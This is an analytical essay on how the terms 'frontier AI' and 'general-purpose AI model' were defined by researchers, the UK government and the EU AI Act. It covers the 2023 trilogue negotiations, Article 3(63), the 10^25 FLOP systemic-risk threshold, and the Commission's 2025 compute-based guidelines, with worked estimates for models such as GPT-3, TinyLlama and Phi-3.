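Shevlane and colleagues had already used "frontier" in a similar way. They define a frontier model as one whose overall ability is close to or above the average of the most capable existing models, and which differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. They reason that a more capable model gives people more ways to do harm, and that researchers understand a new kind of model less well. They call the definition loose, and note that someone would have to choose which tests to average and how much each should count.

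The British government used both meanings within two months. Nerlich (2023) reports in *Frontier AI*, a history of the term, that the government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its September 2023 announcement of the change described frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could severely threaten public safety. The wording closely matches a July blog post by three of the white paper's authors.

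By the end of October, the UK government had officially defined frontier AI as a kind of general-purpose AI, and the definition no longer mentioned danger. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's introduction to the summit at Bletchley Park, defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed "today's most advanced models".

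In its discussion paper, the UK government counted the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) as frontier AI. It did not count AlphaGo, the protein-structure model AlphaFold or the image generator DALL·E 3, because they couldn't do as wide a variety of tasks. An earlier DALL·E was one of the Stanford group's examples of a foundation model, so "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI" don't cover all the same models here. The summit still covered some dangerous narrow systems, because the UK government said that nobody could know how general the riskiest future AI would be.

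Schuett also calls a frontier model a special type of general-purpose AI model in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, which he completed after the second AI summit, held in Seoul in 2024. He writes that "frontier" compares a model with other existing models, while "general-purpose" puts more emphasis on the range of its abilities. This is close to the second sentence of footnote 9, but here Schuett uses the term that he and his co-authors had avoided. He takes his definition of a frontier model from the safety commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul and the British government published. He describes the definitions by Shevlane and colleagues and by Anderljung and colleagues as similar.

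The two definitions of "frontier AI" classify a model similarly when its developer releases it, but less so later. Suppose a leading model can help a non-expert make a biological weapon, and three years later dozens of models are better. The model is no longer at the frontier by Shevlane and colleagues' definition, which compares models with each other, but it still is by Anderljung and colleagues' definition, because it is still dangerous. Conversely, if years of testing showed that the best model in the world was harmless, it would be frontier AI only by Shevlane and colleagues' definition.

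| Test system | Anderljung and colleagues | Shevlane and colleagues | UK government, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier sold to many industries | No | No | No |
| Chemistry model that predicts toxicity | No, left to other laws | No | No, though the summit could discuss such models |
| One-billion-parameter language model | No | No | No |
| GPT-3 | No | In 2020, but not now | In 2020, but not now |
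| Leading model of late 2026 | Yes, as long as it could be dangerous | Yes, until better models leave it behind | Yes, until better models leave it behind |

The British column depends on "today's" always meaning the present day. If it means October 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4's level and increasingly ordinary models will pass it, just as Llama 3.2 1B outscored GPT-3 on MMLU.

At Bletchley Park, "frontier AI" usually had its comparative meaning. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries by the discussion chairs, refers to "GPT4 and equivalents" as the latest frontier AI systems. According to one chair, these systems made it slightly easier for unskilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design weapons. That is well short of the severe risk that Anderljung and colleagues had included in their definition four months earlier.

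### Is "frontier" the right word?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, examined the definition in a series of workshops with another think tank in the summer of 2023. Toner and Fist wrote up their own conclusions. Fist had co-written the white paper, and Toner was on the board of OpenAI's non-profit.

They argue that "frontier" should mean the moving cutting edge. A definition based on risk would include models far behind the best ones over time, which is not how people use the word. Regulators would still have to decide whether to cover only models with unprecedented abilities or to include some slightly behind them.

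The word "frontier" does suggest the most advanced models, but a definition based on dangerous capabilities is better suited to strict safety rules. A model that can help make a weapon doesn't become safer when a better model comes out. It may become more of a problem, because by then more people can get hold of it. The Institute for Law & AI similarly objects that a law based on a moving frontier would not cover harmful models that are no longer at the cutting edge, and would need constant updating.

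Whether a law should use a moving frontier depends on what the law requires. Toner and Fist thought that most safety rules were not ready, and proposed starting with a register in which companies would report their training compute, test results and security measures. A moving frontier is suitable for a register because governments know least about the newest models. It makes much less sense for a licence, since a company could escape the requirement by waiting for its competitors to overtake it.

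Toner and Fist also doubt that compute alone can define the class. AI developers would have an incentive to count their compute in ways that keep them below a threshold, much as some American bank customers split large payments because banks have to report transactions above $10,000. A regulator could also look at benchmark results, training cost or the number of users. It could start with a very high compute threshold and use the other criteria to add models, or start with a wide class and let companies show that they should be exempt. The first approach spares small firms from having to prove that they are harmless, while the second is safer if somebody finds a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Toner and Fist don't choose between them or settle how to treat narrow models such as AlphaFold, which could pose serious risks in a more advanced form.

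Other critics objected to the word "frontier". In *The harms of terminology*, published in *AI and Ethics*, Helfrich (2024) argued that people should reject the term "frontier AI" because it does harm. *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, criticises the metaphor. Americans have long used talk of frontiers and land grabs to excuse conquest and exploitation, and the essay warns that the same could happen with AI.

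"Frontier" flatters the companies it describes. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* notes that the word is associated with discovery and innovation and is well received in Washington, where President Kennedy called his programme the New Frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum three weeks after the white paper came out. But Anderljung and colleagues used the term to argue for regulating such companies through licences and inspections. Nerlich points out that they linked the word to danger, whereas earlier uses had mostly been neutral or positive.

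Jack Stilgoe, a researcher on responsible innovation whom Nerlich quotes, was more worried that the government had let the AI industry set the agenda for the Bletchley summit. He complained that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI" and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". Nerlich found the phrase in Chinese news reports from 2018, so OpenAI probably didn't coin it. Stilgoe's point about industry influence is stronger, because eight of the white paper's 24 authors listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab as an affiliation, and OpenAI published the paper on its own website.

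The best reply to criticism of the term "frontier AI" is that a narrow term leaves room for other laws. Anderljung and colleagues call for urgent action on the harms of existing AI and present their proposal as one part of a wider policy. The UK government likewise said that other international bodies were already working on bias, misinformation and job losses. This answers the charge that the term denies those harms, but not the complaint that it draws attention away from them. A prime minister can host only a few summits, and this one was about frontier AI. But that complaint is about priorities rather than the term, because the summit would have had the same focus if the models had a different name.

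Critics of the "frontier" metaphor still need a name for the few models that might be very dangerous, and "general-purpose AI" includes far too many others. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Seger and others preferred "highly-capable foundation models", which uses the first two parts of Anderljung and colleagues' definition without the word "frontier". That term continues to cover a model after better ones appear and doesn't sound like a slogan, but legislators would still have to decide what "highly capable" means.

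## The definition that became law, 2023 to 2024

When Parliament and the Council began negotiating in June 2023, they defined "general-purpose AI" differently, and Parliament also had its own term, "foundation model", for the models inside AI systems. They spent much of the autumn arguing about whether the AI Act should regulate models. The final Act does regulate them, but calls them "general-purpose AI models". It places light duties on all providers of these models and heavier duties on providers of the most capable ones.

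### The October plan

On 17 October 2023, Spain, which held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, sent the other governments a note listing "landing zones", possible compromises not yet drafted as legal text. In it, Spain suggested defining a foundation model as one "capable to competently perform a wide range of distinctive tasks". This dropped Parliament's conditions about broad training data and general output, and added a standard of quality that both the Council's and Parliament's own definitions had lacked. Follow-up rules would set benchmarks for the tasks and for how well a model had to do them.

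The note proposed basic documentation duties for every provider of a foundation model. Providers of "very capable" foundation models would also have to submit to outside testing and manage risks to things such as public health and democracy. Similar duties would apply to general-purpose AI systems "at scale", meaning those with 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. (The EU's Digital Markets Act uses the same two numbers to identify the largest online platforms.)

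Very capable models were those whose abilities "go beyond the current state-of-the-art" and which people might not yet fully understand. Nobody had a good way to measure that, so the note proposed using a training compute threshold instead, set at about the level of the best models expected in 2024 and 2025. A provider above the threshold could argue that its model did not belong in the class, and a new AI Office could add models below it. Most of this mechanism is in the final Act.

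The categories overlapped, so a company that trained a leading model and sold a popular chatbot built on it would have had duties under all three. Google's lobbying paper from the same month, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), made the fair complaint that nobody could tell an ordinary foundation model from general-purpose AI. Google wanted the class for systems at scale removed, and it was gone by late November.

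### Should the Act regulate models at all?

The talks nearly collapsed on 9 November. Several governments, led by France, Germany and Italy, told a Council working group that they opposed any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) attributes the governments' change to pressure from national AI companies. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany feared that regulation would slow their efforts to catch up with American and Chinese rivals.

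In a joint paper on 18 November, the three governments argued that the risks lay in "the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They therefore wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI systems and their uses, and developers of foundation models to follow a code of conduct and publish technical sheets about their models. Penalties would come only after repeated breaches. "This is a declaration of war," a parliament official told Euractiv (2023). France, Germany and Italy have nearly half of the EU's population, and Table.Media reported that the Council was unlikely to reach the majority it needed without them.

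Their argument about risk works for a CV-screening tool, which does harm only when somebody uses it. But company B, which builds the tool, would still have had little power to make company A explain how it trained the underlying model. The argument is weaker still for a model that helps somebody design a weapon, because no provider sells a product for that use.

Their argument about timing was better. The joint paper warned against "untested norms", and nobody had agreed on how to test these models. That is a reason to keep the technical details out of the law, but it doesn't justify having no binding duties.

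### How "foundation model" disappeared

The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November. DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023) quotes its definitions, which replace "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". Kohn and van Neerven thought the new term meant the same as the old one. Nine days later, the Council of the European Union said in a note that a text about general-purpose AI models "ensures that the approach is technology-neutral".

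That reason is sensible, since "foundation model" describes a way of making models, and a law that used the term could miss an equally capable model made differently. The change may also have made the deal easier to accept, because the Council had used "general-purpose AI" since 2021 and three governments had just rejected rules for "foundation models" by name.

The definition changed with each draft. The 6 December version comes from the *Compromise proposal* that negotiators had when the last round of talks began.

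| Text | Term | What changed in the definition | Compute threshold for the stricter class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October | Foundation model | Must competently perform a wide range of "distinctive" tasks | Level of the best models expected in 2024 and 2025 |
| 5 November | Foundation model | Must also be "large" and trained on a large amount of data | Commission to set criteria within 18 months |
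| 19 November | General-purpose AI model | Large-scale training becomes an example, not a condition | Based on compute |
| 28 November | General-purpose AI model | Others must be able to build it into their products; research before release is exempt | 10^26 FLOP |
| 6 December | General-purpose AI model | Must display "significant generality"; "distinctive" becomes "distinct"; the research exemption is missing | 10^25 FLOP |
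| Final Act | General-purpose AI model | The research exemption returns | 10^25 FLOP |

The last round began at 3 p.m. on 6 December. Negotiators settled the rules for models within the first 22 hours and agreed on the whole Act shortly before midnight on 8 December. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach to models seemed to have prevailed, with the codes that France, Germany and Italy wanted only supplementing the law.

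The Act establishes the principle that model providers have binding duties, but the three governments got more of what they wanted on the substance of those duties. Parliament had wanted every provider of a foundation model to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and democracy. Under the deal, most providers only have to document their models, help the companies that build on them, follow copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The November draft required every provider to evaluate its models by standard methods, but that duty now applies only to the class of models under stricter rules. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, describes the result as a mixture of Parliament's substance, the Council's structure and elements of the EU's laws on online platforms.

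Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council followed on 21 May.

### Article 3(63), phrase by phrase

Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose AI model mentions training "with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". Self-supervision means learning by predicting parts of the training data. The phrase follows the words "including where", so it is an example, not a condition. Recital 97 also mentions other methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. If a developer trained an equally capable model on very little data, the Act would cover it, whereas Parliament's definition of a foundation model would not have.

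The model must also display "significant generality", which neither the article nor the recitals define. The phrase may be redundant, since a model that can do a wide range of distinct tasks is general by most people's standards. But recital 97 lists generality and the ability to do many tasks as two separate characteristics, and courts are reluctant to treat words in a law as meaningless. The phrase could plausibly stop people from reaching a "wide range" by splitting one task into many. A classifier that finds defects in timber, castings, fabrics and food arguably does four tasks, but few people would say it displays significant generality.

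The word "competently" sets how well a model must perform tasks. The draft of 19 November has it in square brackets, which usually mark wording that negotiators have not yet agreed on. The October plan would have used official benchmarks to measure competence, but the Act sets none for this purpose, so it is unclear how good a translation or a summary has to be. The word can still exclude models that do most tasks badly.

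The tasks must be "distinct", meaning different from one another. The earlier word, "distinctive", means characteristic, which makes little sense here, but it remains in recitals 98 and 99. Unlike Parliament's definition and the Future of Life Institute's, Article 3(63) does not depend on whether the developer planned the tasks. Gato, which DeepMind trained on 604 tasks, could therefore qualify on those tasks alone if it performed them competently. The article also leaves out adaptation. BERT needs fine-tuning for almost every practical task, so it probably does not qualify, although it was one of the original examples of a foundation model.

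The Act covers a model "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", for instance as a download or through an online interface. According to the European Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, this normally includes a model that a company uses only inside its own product. The rules therefore apply even if a developer sells only a finished chatbot, which is how Brakel and Uuk thought Claude was sold.

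It must also be possible to integrate the model into "a variety of downstream systems or applications". This condition excludes very little, since even an image classifier can become part of a medical device, a sorting machine or a border-control system.

The last phrase exempts models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they reach the market. Recital 97 narrows the exemption to models used solely for those activities. Read literally, the exemption conflicts with other parts of the Act, because a provider must notify the European Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can be before training ends. The Commission resolves the conflict by applying such duties to models meant for the market. A developer that trained a dangerous model purely for research would have a good case that the Act did not apply, even though Anderljung and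 colleagues had warned that a model could be stolen before its release.

### The guide figure of one billion parameters

Recital 98 gives the only number for the lower class. Models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, "should be considered to display significant generality" and to do a wide range of tasks competently. The 6 December version, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, used weaker wording: such models "can display" significant generality. It also mentioned a power for the Commission to update the technical elements of the definition. The final recital leaves out that power.

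A billion parameters was a low figure even in 2023, since GPT-3 had 175 billion. If a model with only a billion writes poor summaries, the recital suggests that it is still general-purpose, while the word "competently" in the article suggests that it is not. The article should prevail, because recitals create no duties, but a provider would be unwise to rely on that without asking a lawyer.

The figure also fits specialised models badly. Meta's ESM-2 has up to 15 billion parameters and learned by predicting hidden parts of protein sequences, so it meets the recital's description. But biologists use it for several kinds of prediction that are all about proteins, so it would have "significant generality" only on a generous reading of the phrase.

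Recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example of a general-purpose AI model, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video. The European Commission adds that producing only one of these can be enough, and that a model can still qualify after someone fine-tunes it for one task, such as writing code.

### General-purpose AI systems in the final Act

The Act keeps the older term, "general-purpose AI system", for finished products. Article 3(66) defines it as an AI system that is based on a general-purpose AI model and can "serve a variety of purposes", whether people use it directly or build it into other systems. Recital 100 adds that this ability must come from the model. ChatGPT meets the definition, but a CV-screening tool built on the same model does not, because it serves only one purpose.

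In the last days before the deal, the drafters narrowed the definition of a general-purpose AI system. In the 28 November text, such a system could be based on any "AI model". An image classifier sold to hospitals, farms and border police could have qualified, since its customers use it for a variety of purposes. By 6 December, the system had to be based on a general-purpose AI model, so the classifier would no longer qualify.

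The old difficulty with intended purpose remained under the new definitions. Under the Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. In a collection of legal definitions of AI, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues repeat Boine and Rolnick's example of a teacher who decides to mark students' work with a chatbot. It is unclear whether the teacher or the school then has to meet the requirements for high-risk AI.

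### The systemic-risk tier

Article 51 creates a more strictly regulated class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The October plan had required capabilities beyond the state of the art, which by definition no existing model could have.

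Taken literally, the final wording is still very strict, because a model that comes a close second does not match the best. In practice the compute threshold does most of the work. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. (Agence Europe, Kutterer, and Lenhart and colleagues all describe this figure as a computing speed, but it is a total.) The rule of thumb from earlier gives a sense of the scale. A model as big as GPT-3 would reach the threshold after training on

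10^25 ÷ (6 × 175 billion) ≈ 9.5 trillion tokens,

about 32 times as many as GPT-3 saw. A model with one billion parameters would need about 1,700 trillion tokens, more than 500 times as many as TinyLlama, so no phone model will get there soon. The European Commission puts the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros.

The draft of 28 November had set the threshold at 10^26, which probably no model had reached. Negotiators lowered it to 10^25, which brought existing models into the class. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25.

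A provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold.

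Annex XIII lists seven criteria for designation. In the draft, these included the number of parameters, the training data, compute, the kinds of input and output, and the numbers of business and private users. In November, 10,000 business users would have automatically put a model in the stricter class, but now that number is only one factor. Another criterion covers benchmarks, including how many tasks a model can do without extra training and how easily it learns new ones. Uuk and colleagues had proposed much the same tests for deciding whether a system was general-purpose at all.

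"Systemic risk" is a broad term. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) quote the final definition in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. A risk can qualify because of a model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The December draft had required both.

The risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, and Lenhart and colleagues object that nobody knows what this excludes. A strict reading would exclude discrimination, for example, because simple scoring programs can also discriminate, but would include dangers such as weapons design. However, the recital on systemic risk lists harmful bias alongside chemical weapons and models that copy themselves, which suggests that lawmakers intended a looser reading.

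### How close this comes to "frontier AI"

The EU's test for high-impact capabilities is almost the same as the British government's October 2023 test for frontier AI, which required a model to match or exceed "today's most advanced models". Both are aimed at a small group of companies at the cutting edge. The Act's list of systemic risks also includes the weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control that worried Anderljung and colleagues.

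The EU's class is wider in three ways. A model can enter it because it has many users, even if several others are more capable. The risks include harm to fundamental rights as well as severe danger to public safety. And a model does not leave the class automatically when better ones overtake it. GPT-4 fell behind the frontier long ago, and Anderljung and colleagues would not have included it even in 2023, but the Act would still presume that it has high-impact capabilities.

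With a fixed threshold, the presumption continues to apply to a model even after competitors surpass it, until the Commission raises the threshold or accepts the provider's argument against the presumption. This avoids the main weakness of a moving frontier, but the class comes to include many models that are neither leading nor especially dangerous.

| Test system | General-purpose AI model | With systemic risk |
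|---|---|---|
| Image classifier sold to many industries | No | No |
| Chemistry model that predicts toxicity | No | No |
| One-billion-parameter language model | Probably, under recital 98, but doubtful if it does most tasks badly | No |
| GPT-3 | Yes | No, at about a thirtieth of the threshold |
| Leading model of late 2026 | Yes | Yes |

Article 51 does not apply to a narrow model such as the chemistry model, however dangerous it is, because the Commission can designate only a model that already counts as general-purpose. The draft of Annex XIII mentions "biological sequences" as a type of input or output to consider, so lawmakers were thinking about models for biology, but those models must also count as general-purpose before the Commission can designate them.

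### Is the definition too vague?

Gstrein and colleagues call the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI system "rather general" and expect it to need more interpretation, but suggest that lawmakers may have chosen it for its flexibility. The system definition depends on the definition of a model in Article 3(63), which leaves "significant generality" and "competently" unexplained. They criticize Article 51 more harshly, finding it loose on capabilities and "overly precise" on compute. They have the impression that legislators at some point stopped considering technical details and gave the authorities what they needed to investigate the biggest models.

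That may well be what happened, and it was a reasonable choice for the leading models, which count as general-purpose under any reading of the definition. The vagueness mainly affects small developers with a model of one or two billion parameters, who have the fewest lawyers. Their duties would be lighter, which limits the harm, but they still need to know whether the duties apply to them.

Adams, writing in the collection by Lenhart and colleagues, doubts that the law's definition should require competence, because people often regulate others to guard against incompetence. The objection is sound for finished products such as medical chatbots, where bad answers do the harm. The Act deals with such products through its rules for high-risk systems, which include accuracy. For models, the word "competently" is meant to exclude those that attempt everything and do little well. Without it, the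 lower class would be much larger.

### A term that researchers did not use

Another criticism is that "general-purpose AI" was never a scientific category. In *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, Khutsishvili (2025) calls it a "legal construct" for what researchers know as foundation models, and thinks the Act wrongly suggests that such systems are easy to classify. She reports that in a talk at Cambridge, the AI researcher Stuart Russell described general-purpose AI as a model that could quickly learn to behave well in any task environment, and said that it did not yet exist. His description is much closer to artificial general intelligence than to a language model with a billion parameters.

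The confusion is real, because a reader who applies the meaning from Russell's lecture to the Act will misread the law. Khutsishvili is also right that researchers hardly used the phrase before lawmakers did, but some were using it by 2023. Shevlane and colleagues opened their paper on extreme risks with "general-purpose AI systems" seven months before the deal.

The researchers' own term, "foundation model", may not have been better. Khutsishvili gives BERT as an example of a foundation model and treats the two categories as equivalent, but BERT probably falls outside Article 3(63). A law based on "foundation model" would have had to include BERT or depart from researchers' usage, which would have caused the same kind of confusion.

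Her worry about fixed categories is stronger. The Commission can change the compute threshold by a delegated act, a follow-up rule that Parliament and the Council can block but do not have to negotiate. Changing the definition in Article 3(63), however, takes a new law. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mentions no change to this definition.

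### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Google made the most detailed case against a compute threshold. It argued that the threshold would treat two models trained with the same compute alike, even if one was much safer because its developer had cleaned the data and tested for safety throughout, while the other's developer had done neither. It also noted that small models such as Mistral 7B had turned out surprisingly capable, and that a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one. Google preferred benchmarks, which it compared to crash tests for cars.

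The example of the two companies shows little, because the threshold determines which companies have to test for safety, not which have passed. A careful company should also be in the class, and will find the duties easier to meet. Google conceded that scale and capability were linked if the design, training method and data stayed the same. It also called benchmarks "very nascent" and wanted voluntary codes to work out the details, which would have left the Act without a usable threshold in the meantime. Google had an interest in that outcome because it was training models of that size.

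The point about small models is harder to answer. If algorithms have kept improving at the rate the UK government cited, matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in late 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2026, well below the threshold. Lenhart and colleagues add that companies may design models to stay just under the threshold. The Commission can designate such models individually, but only if it notices them.

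In its October note, the Council had called compute a proxy, derived from research on language models alone, and expected better measures to replace it. The final Act partly follows that plan. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds and add benchmarks when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

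## How the Commission applies the definition, 2025 to 2026

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Companies needed to know by then which models counted, but Article 3(63) does not specify how much generality is "significant" or how well a model has to perform its tasks. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, proposed a working test in April 2025, and the Commission published the final version on 18 July.

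### The April proposal

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which was open for comments until 22 May, proposed that a model that could generate text or images would normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^22 FLOP. The AI Office called this a rebuttable presumption, meaning it would hold unless there was evidence against it. The presumption also applied below that threshold, where a text model would normally fall outside the definition. A model that generated neither text nor images could still qualify if it was comparably general and capable.

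The AI Office considered testing models directly, but thought benchmarks were "still too immature" to classify them reliably. It also wanted a test that small companies could apply easily, and training compute is easy to estimate. Using compute also filled a gap in the Act, where the recital with the guide figure of one billion parameters mentions "a large amount of data" but gives no amount. Since training compute grows with both model size and the amount of data, one compute threshold could replace separate thresholds for each.

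To choose the threshold, the AI Office looked at four models with between 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters. Training them took between 3 × 10^21 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fortyfold range, so the threshold of 10^22 FLOP was at best a rough figure.

### The July guidelines

The final threshold is ten times higher than the draft one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model meets the "indicative criterion" if its training compute "is greater than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language" as text or audio. A model above the same compute threshold also meets the criterion if it generates images or video from text. Text includes computer code, and audio includes speech.

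The Commission explains the higher figure in a footnote. Several of its earlier examples had taken less than 10^23 FLOP to train, but it no longer considered them typical of the models the Act should cover, because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research. This explanation fits only two of the three models below the new threshold. The third, with 3.8 billion parameters, is still on the Commission's new list of eight examples, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The other seven range from about 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

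The European Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but the Commission included them because they can produce such varied content. Models that generate only speech now meet the criterion in the same way as text models, whereas in April they would have needed benchmark results to show that they qualified.

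The Commission also stopped calling the test a presumption, perhaps because the Act creates one only for the systemic-risk tier. The two versions work similarly. A model that meets the criterion does not count as general-purpose if it "exceptionally" lacks generality or competence, and a model that fails the criterion does count if it exceptionally has both. Article 3(63) therefore remains the legal test. Since the guidelines don't define "significant generality" either, a company with an unusual model still has to interpret the phrase for itself.

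### The Commission's examples

The European Commission gives one example of a model that is likely to count as general-purpose AI, a language model trained on a broad range of text with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. Most of its examples of models that don't count took as much compute but do only a narrow set of tasks. These models transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen pictures, fill in damaged parts of pictures, play chess or video games, model the weather, or generate music or sound effects.

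The transcription model meets the criterion because it produces text, but it falls under the exception because it can do only one job. The chess and weather models don't meet the criterion, since they generate neither language nor pictures from text.

The Commission's reasoning about the picture-sharpening model is faulty, although its conclusion is right. The Commission writes that the model meets the criterion because it generates images, but the criterion requires the model to generate images from text. The April draft included any model that could generate images, so the reasoning is probably left over from that draft.

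In April, the AI Office had also listed a model trained only on code as a likely exception, because it considered coding a narrow set of tasks. The Commission dropped this example and specified that text includes code. That was sensible, because someone who can get programs written on request can use them for accounting, statistics, web design or almost anything else that computers do. A provider could still argue that its coding model lacks significant generality, but it can no longer cite an official example.

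### Working out the numbers

The European Commission suggests two ways to estimate training compute. A company can multiply the number of chips it used by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For most large language models it can instead use the familiar rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × training tokens. The 6 is there because the model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to learn from it. For GPT-3 the result is

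6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP,

about three times the threshold. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens comes to only 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, more than 800 times too little. To reach the threshold, its developer would need

10^23 ÷ (6 × 1 billion) ≈ 17 trillion tokens,

over 50 times as many as GPT-3's.

DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that training on 20 tokens per parameter makes roughly the best use of a fixed amount of compute. At that ratio, a model would need about 29 billion parameters to reach the Commission's 10^23 FLOP. A model with the recital's one billion parameters would therefore reach that figure only with an enormous amount of training data. Developers now train small models on far more text than the ratio implies, because a small model is cheap to run however long its training took.

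The table compares the recital's parameter figure with the two compute thresholds. Three of the Commission's unnamed example models match the published sizes and token counts of TinyLlama, Phi-3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B.

| Language model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | At least a billion parameters? | Above 10^22 (April)? | Above 10^23 (July)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
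| Small model at 20 tokens per parameter | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | Yes | No | No |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 3 trillion | 2 × 10^22 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phi-3 | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

By the recital's wording, TinyLlama should count as general-purpose because of its size and the amount of text it was trained on. The Commission answers that 10^23 FLOP is typical of models trained on large amounts of data "as of the time of writing". The meaning of "a large amount of data" would then change as training sets grow. This reading of a vague phrase is defensible and generous to small developers, but lawmakers in 2023 would surely have called three trillion tokens a large amount.

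Phi-3 is harder to classify because it scored about 69% on MMLU, a test of knowledge, compared with about 44% for GPT-3, but only GPT-3 used enough training compute to meet the Commission's criterion. GPT-3 took four times as much compute because it has 46 times as many parameters. Its developers trained it on much less text than a model of its size could use, which helps to explain its lower score. The Commission could still treat Phi-3 as general-purpose under the exception for capable models below the threshold, but that exception is for unusual cases, and small models that outperform GPT-3 are now common.

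Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, makes training compute a less reliable measure of a model's ability. Under the European Commission's method, the small model's developer doesn't have to count the compute used to train the larger one. Google cited distillation in 2023 as an argument against compute thresholds, and the guidelines do little to address that argument.

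### When the two methods disagree

The two ways of estimating compute can also give different answers. The European Commission puts its last example, a language model with one billion parameters, at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the highest figure of the eight examples. It calculated this from 370,000 hours of chip time, assuming the chips ran at half their peak speed. By the rule of thumb, a model of that size would have needed about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other model on the list.

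The chip hours match those Meta published for Llama 3.2 1B, which it trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives about 7 × 10^22 FLOP for that model, which is below the threshold. The chips probably ran far below half their peak speed, so the Commission may have based its criterion partly on a model that doesn't meet it.

Providers may choose either method, as long as they believe their estimate is accurate to within 30%. That is enough for most models, but developers of models very close to the threshold can't rely on the estimate alone. For example, one image generator on the list used about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP if its chips ran at 50% of full speed, but would fall below the threshold if they ran at 46%.

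### The five test systems

| Test system | April 2025 proposal | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier sold to many industries | No | No |
| Chemistry model that predicts toxicity | No | No |
| One-billion-parameter language model | If trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens or more | If trained on about 17 trillion tokens or more, or if exceptionally general and competent |
| GPT-3 | Yes | Yes |
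| Leading model of late 2026 | Yes | Yes |

The image classifier chooses labels for pictures and doesn't generate language or images, so neither test covers it, however many industries buy it. Most of the vision start-ups that thought they were selling general-purpose AI in 2022 would now find that their products clearly fall outside the definition.

The chemistry model falls outside the definition for the same reason as the Commission's weather model. More compute would not change that, and neither would evidence that someone had used the model to look for poisons. The guidelines also make it easier to classify ESM-2, the protein model that seemed to fit the recital. Nobody can use protein sequences to communicate or reason, so they are not language in the Commission's sense, and ESM-2 probably falls outside the definition too.

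The language model on a phone is the only test system whose classification depends on how much compute was used to train it. Two models of the same size could fall on opposite sides of the 10^23 FLOP threshold, even if users could hardly tell them apart. Even small companies can afford a training run that large. If they release the model under a genuinely free licence and don't charge for it, they are exempt from most of the documentation duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

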